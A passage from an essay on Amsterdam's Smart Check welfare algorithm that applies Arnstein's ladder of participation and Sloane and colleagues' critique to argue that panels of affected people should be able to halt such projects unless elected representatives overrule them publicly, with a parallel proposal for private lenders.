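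Stopping was the right decision on this evidence, since the system had failed at both its aims. Green's demand that institutions test people and algorithms together before relying on them also looks sensible, because a city that trusted its internal tests would have put the model into use. But the applications went back to caseworkers whose own bias had shown up in the tests, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

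### Token participation and real power

Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), which uses the project's Dutch name, credits the Participation Council with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm, although the council had asked the city to abandon it.

Sherry Arnstein described this kind of participation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). On the lowest two of the ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to change what people think. On the middle three, informing, consultation and placation, people may hear and speak, but officials still make the decisions. Arnstein called these tokenism. People share or hold power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. A public register informs people, and the 2019 juries were a form of consultation. The Participation Council could advise and win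 small changes, which is roughly what Arnstein meant by placation.

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) add that participation is often unpaid labour. For example, web users who label pictures to prove they are human may be producing training data for a company. Consultation can also exploit people if an organisation uses their experience to improve and advertise its product but gives them nothing lasting in return. Sloane and colleagues want organisations to recognise and pay for this work.

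Paying people doesn't prevent tokenism, since the jurors received £500 and decided nothing. Inviting them earlier doesn't prevent it either if they may discuss only the design. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council and other advocates cared more about rising living costs and the many documents recipients have to supply. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. A panel that may comment only on a list of 15 characteristics can't put such a proposal on the agenda.

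A public body could reasonably let a panel of affected people stop a project before development starts, unless elected representatives overrule the panel in a public vote and give their reasons. The panel would need pay, its own technical adviser and access to all test results. In Amsterdam, the letter of March 2022 would then have forced a vote a year before the pilot. This arrangement also addresses the objection that fifteen people have no mandate to decide for a whole city, because elected representatives would still have the final say and would have to exercise it in public.

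The project manager doubted that the Participation Council would ever have accepted Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal. If he was right, the elected council could still have overruled the Participation Council. A stronger objection is that stopping early might have kept the caseworkers' bias hidden, because the city discovered it while developing the model. But a city can test its caseworkers for bias without building anything to replace them.

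A private lender has no elected council to overrule a panel, and it has a legitimate interest in choosing its own risks. A panel of borrowers and refused applicants could instead have the right to demand an independent test of the ten-point penalty, with the results going to the regulator. The lender would still set its pass mark, but it would have to defend the penalty to the regulator, which could order a change if the test showed the penalty was unlawful.
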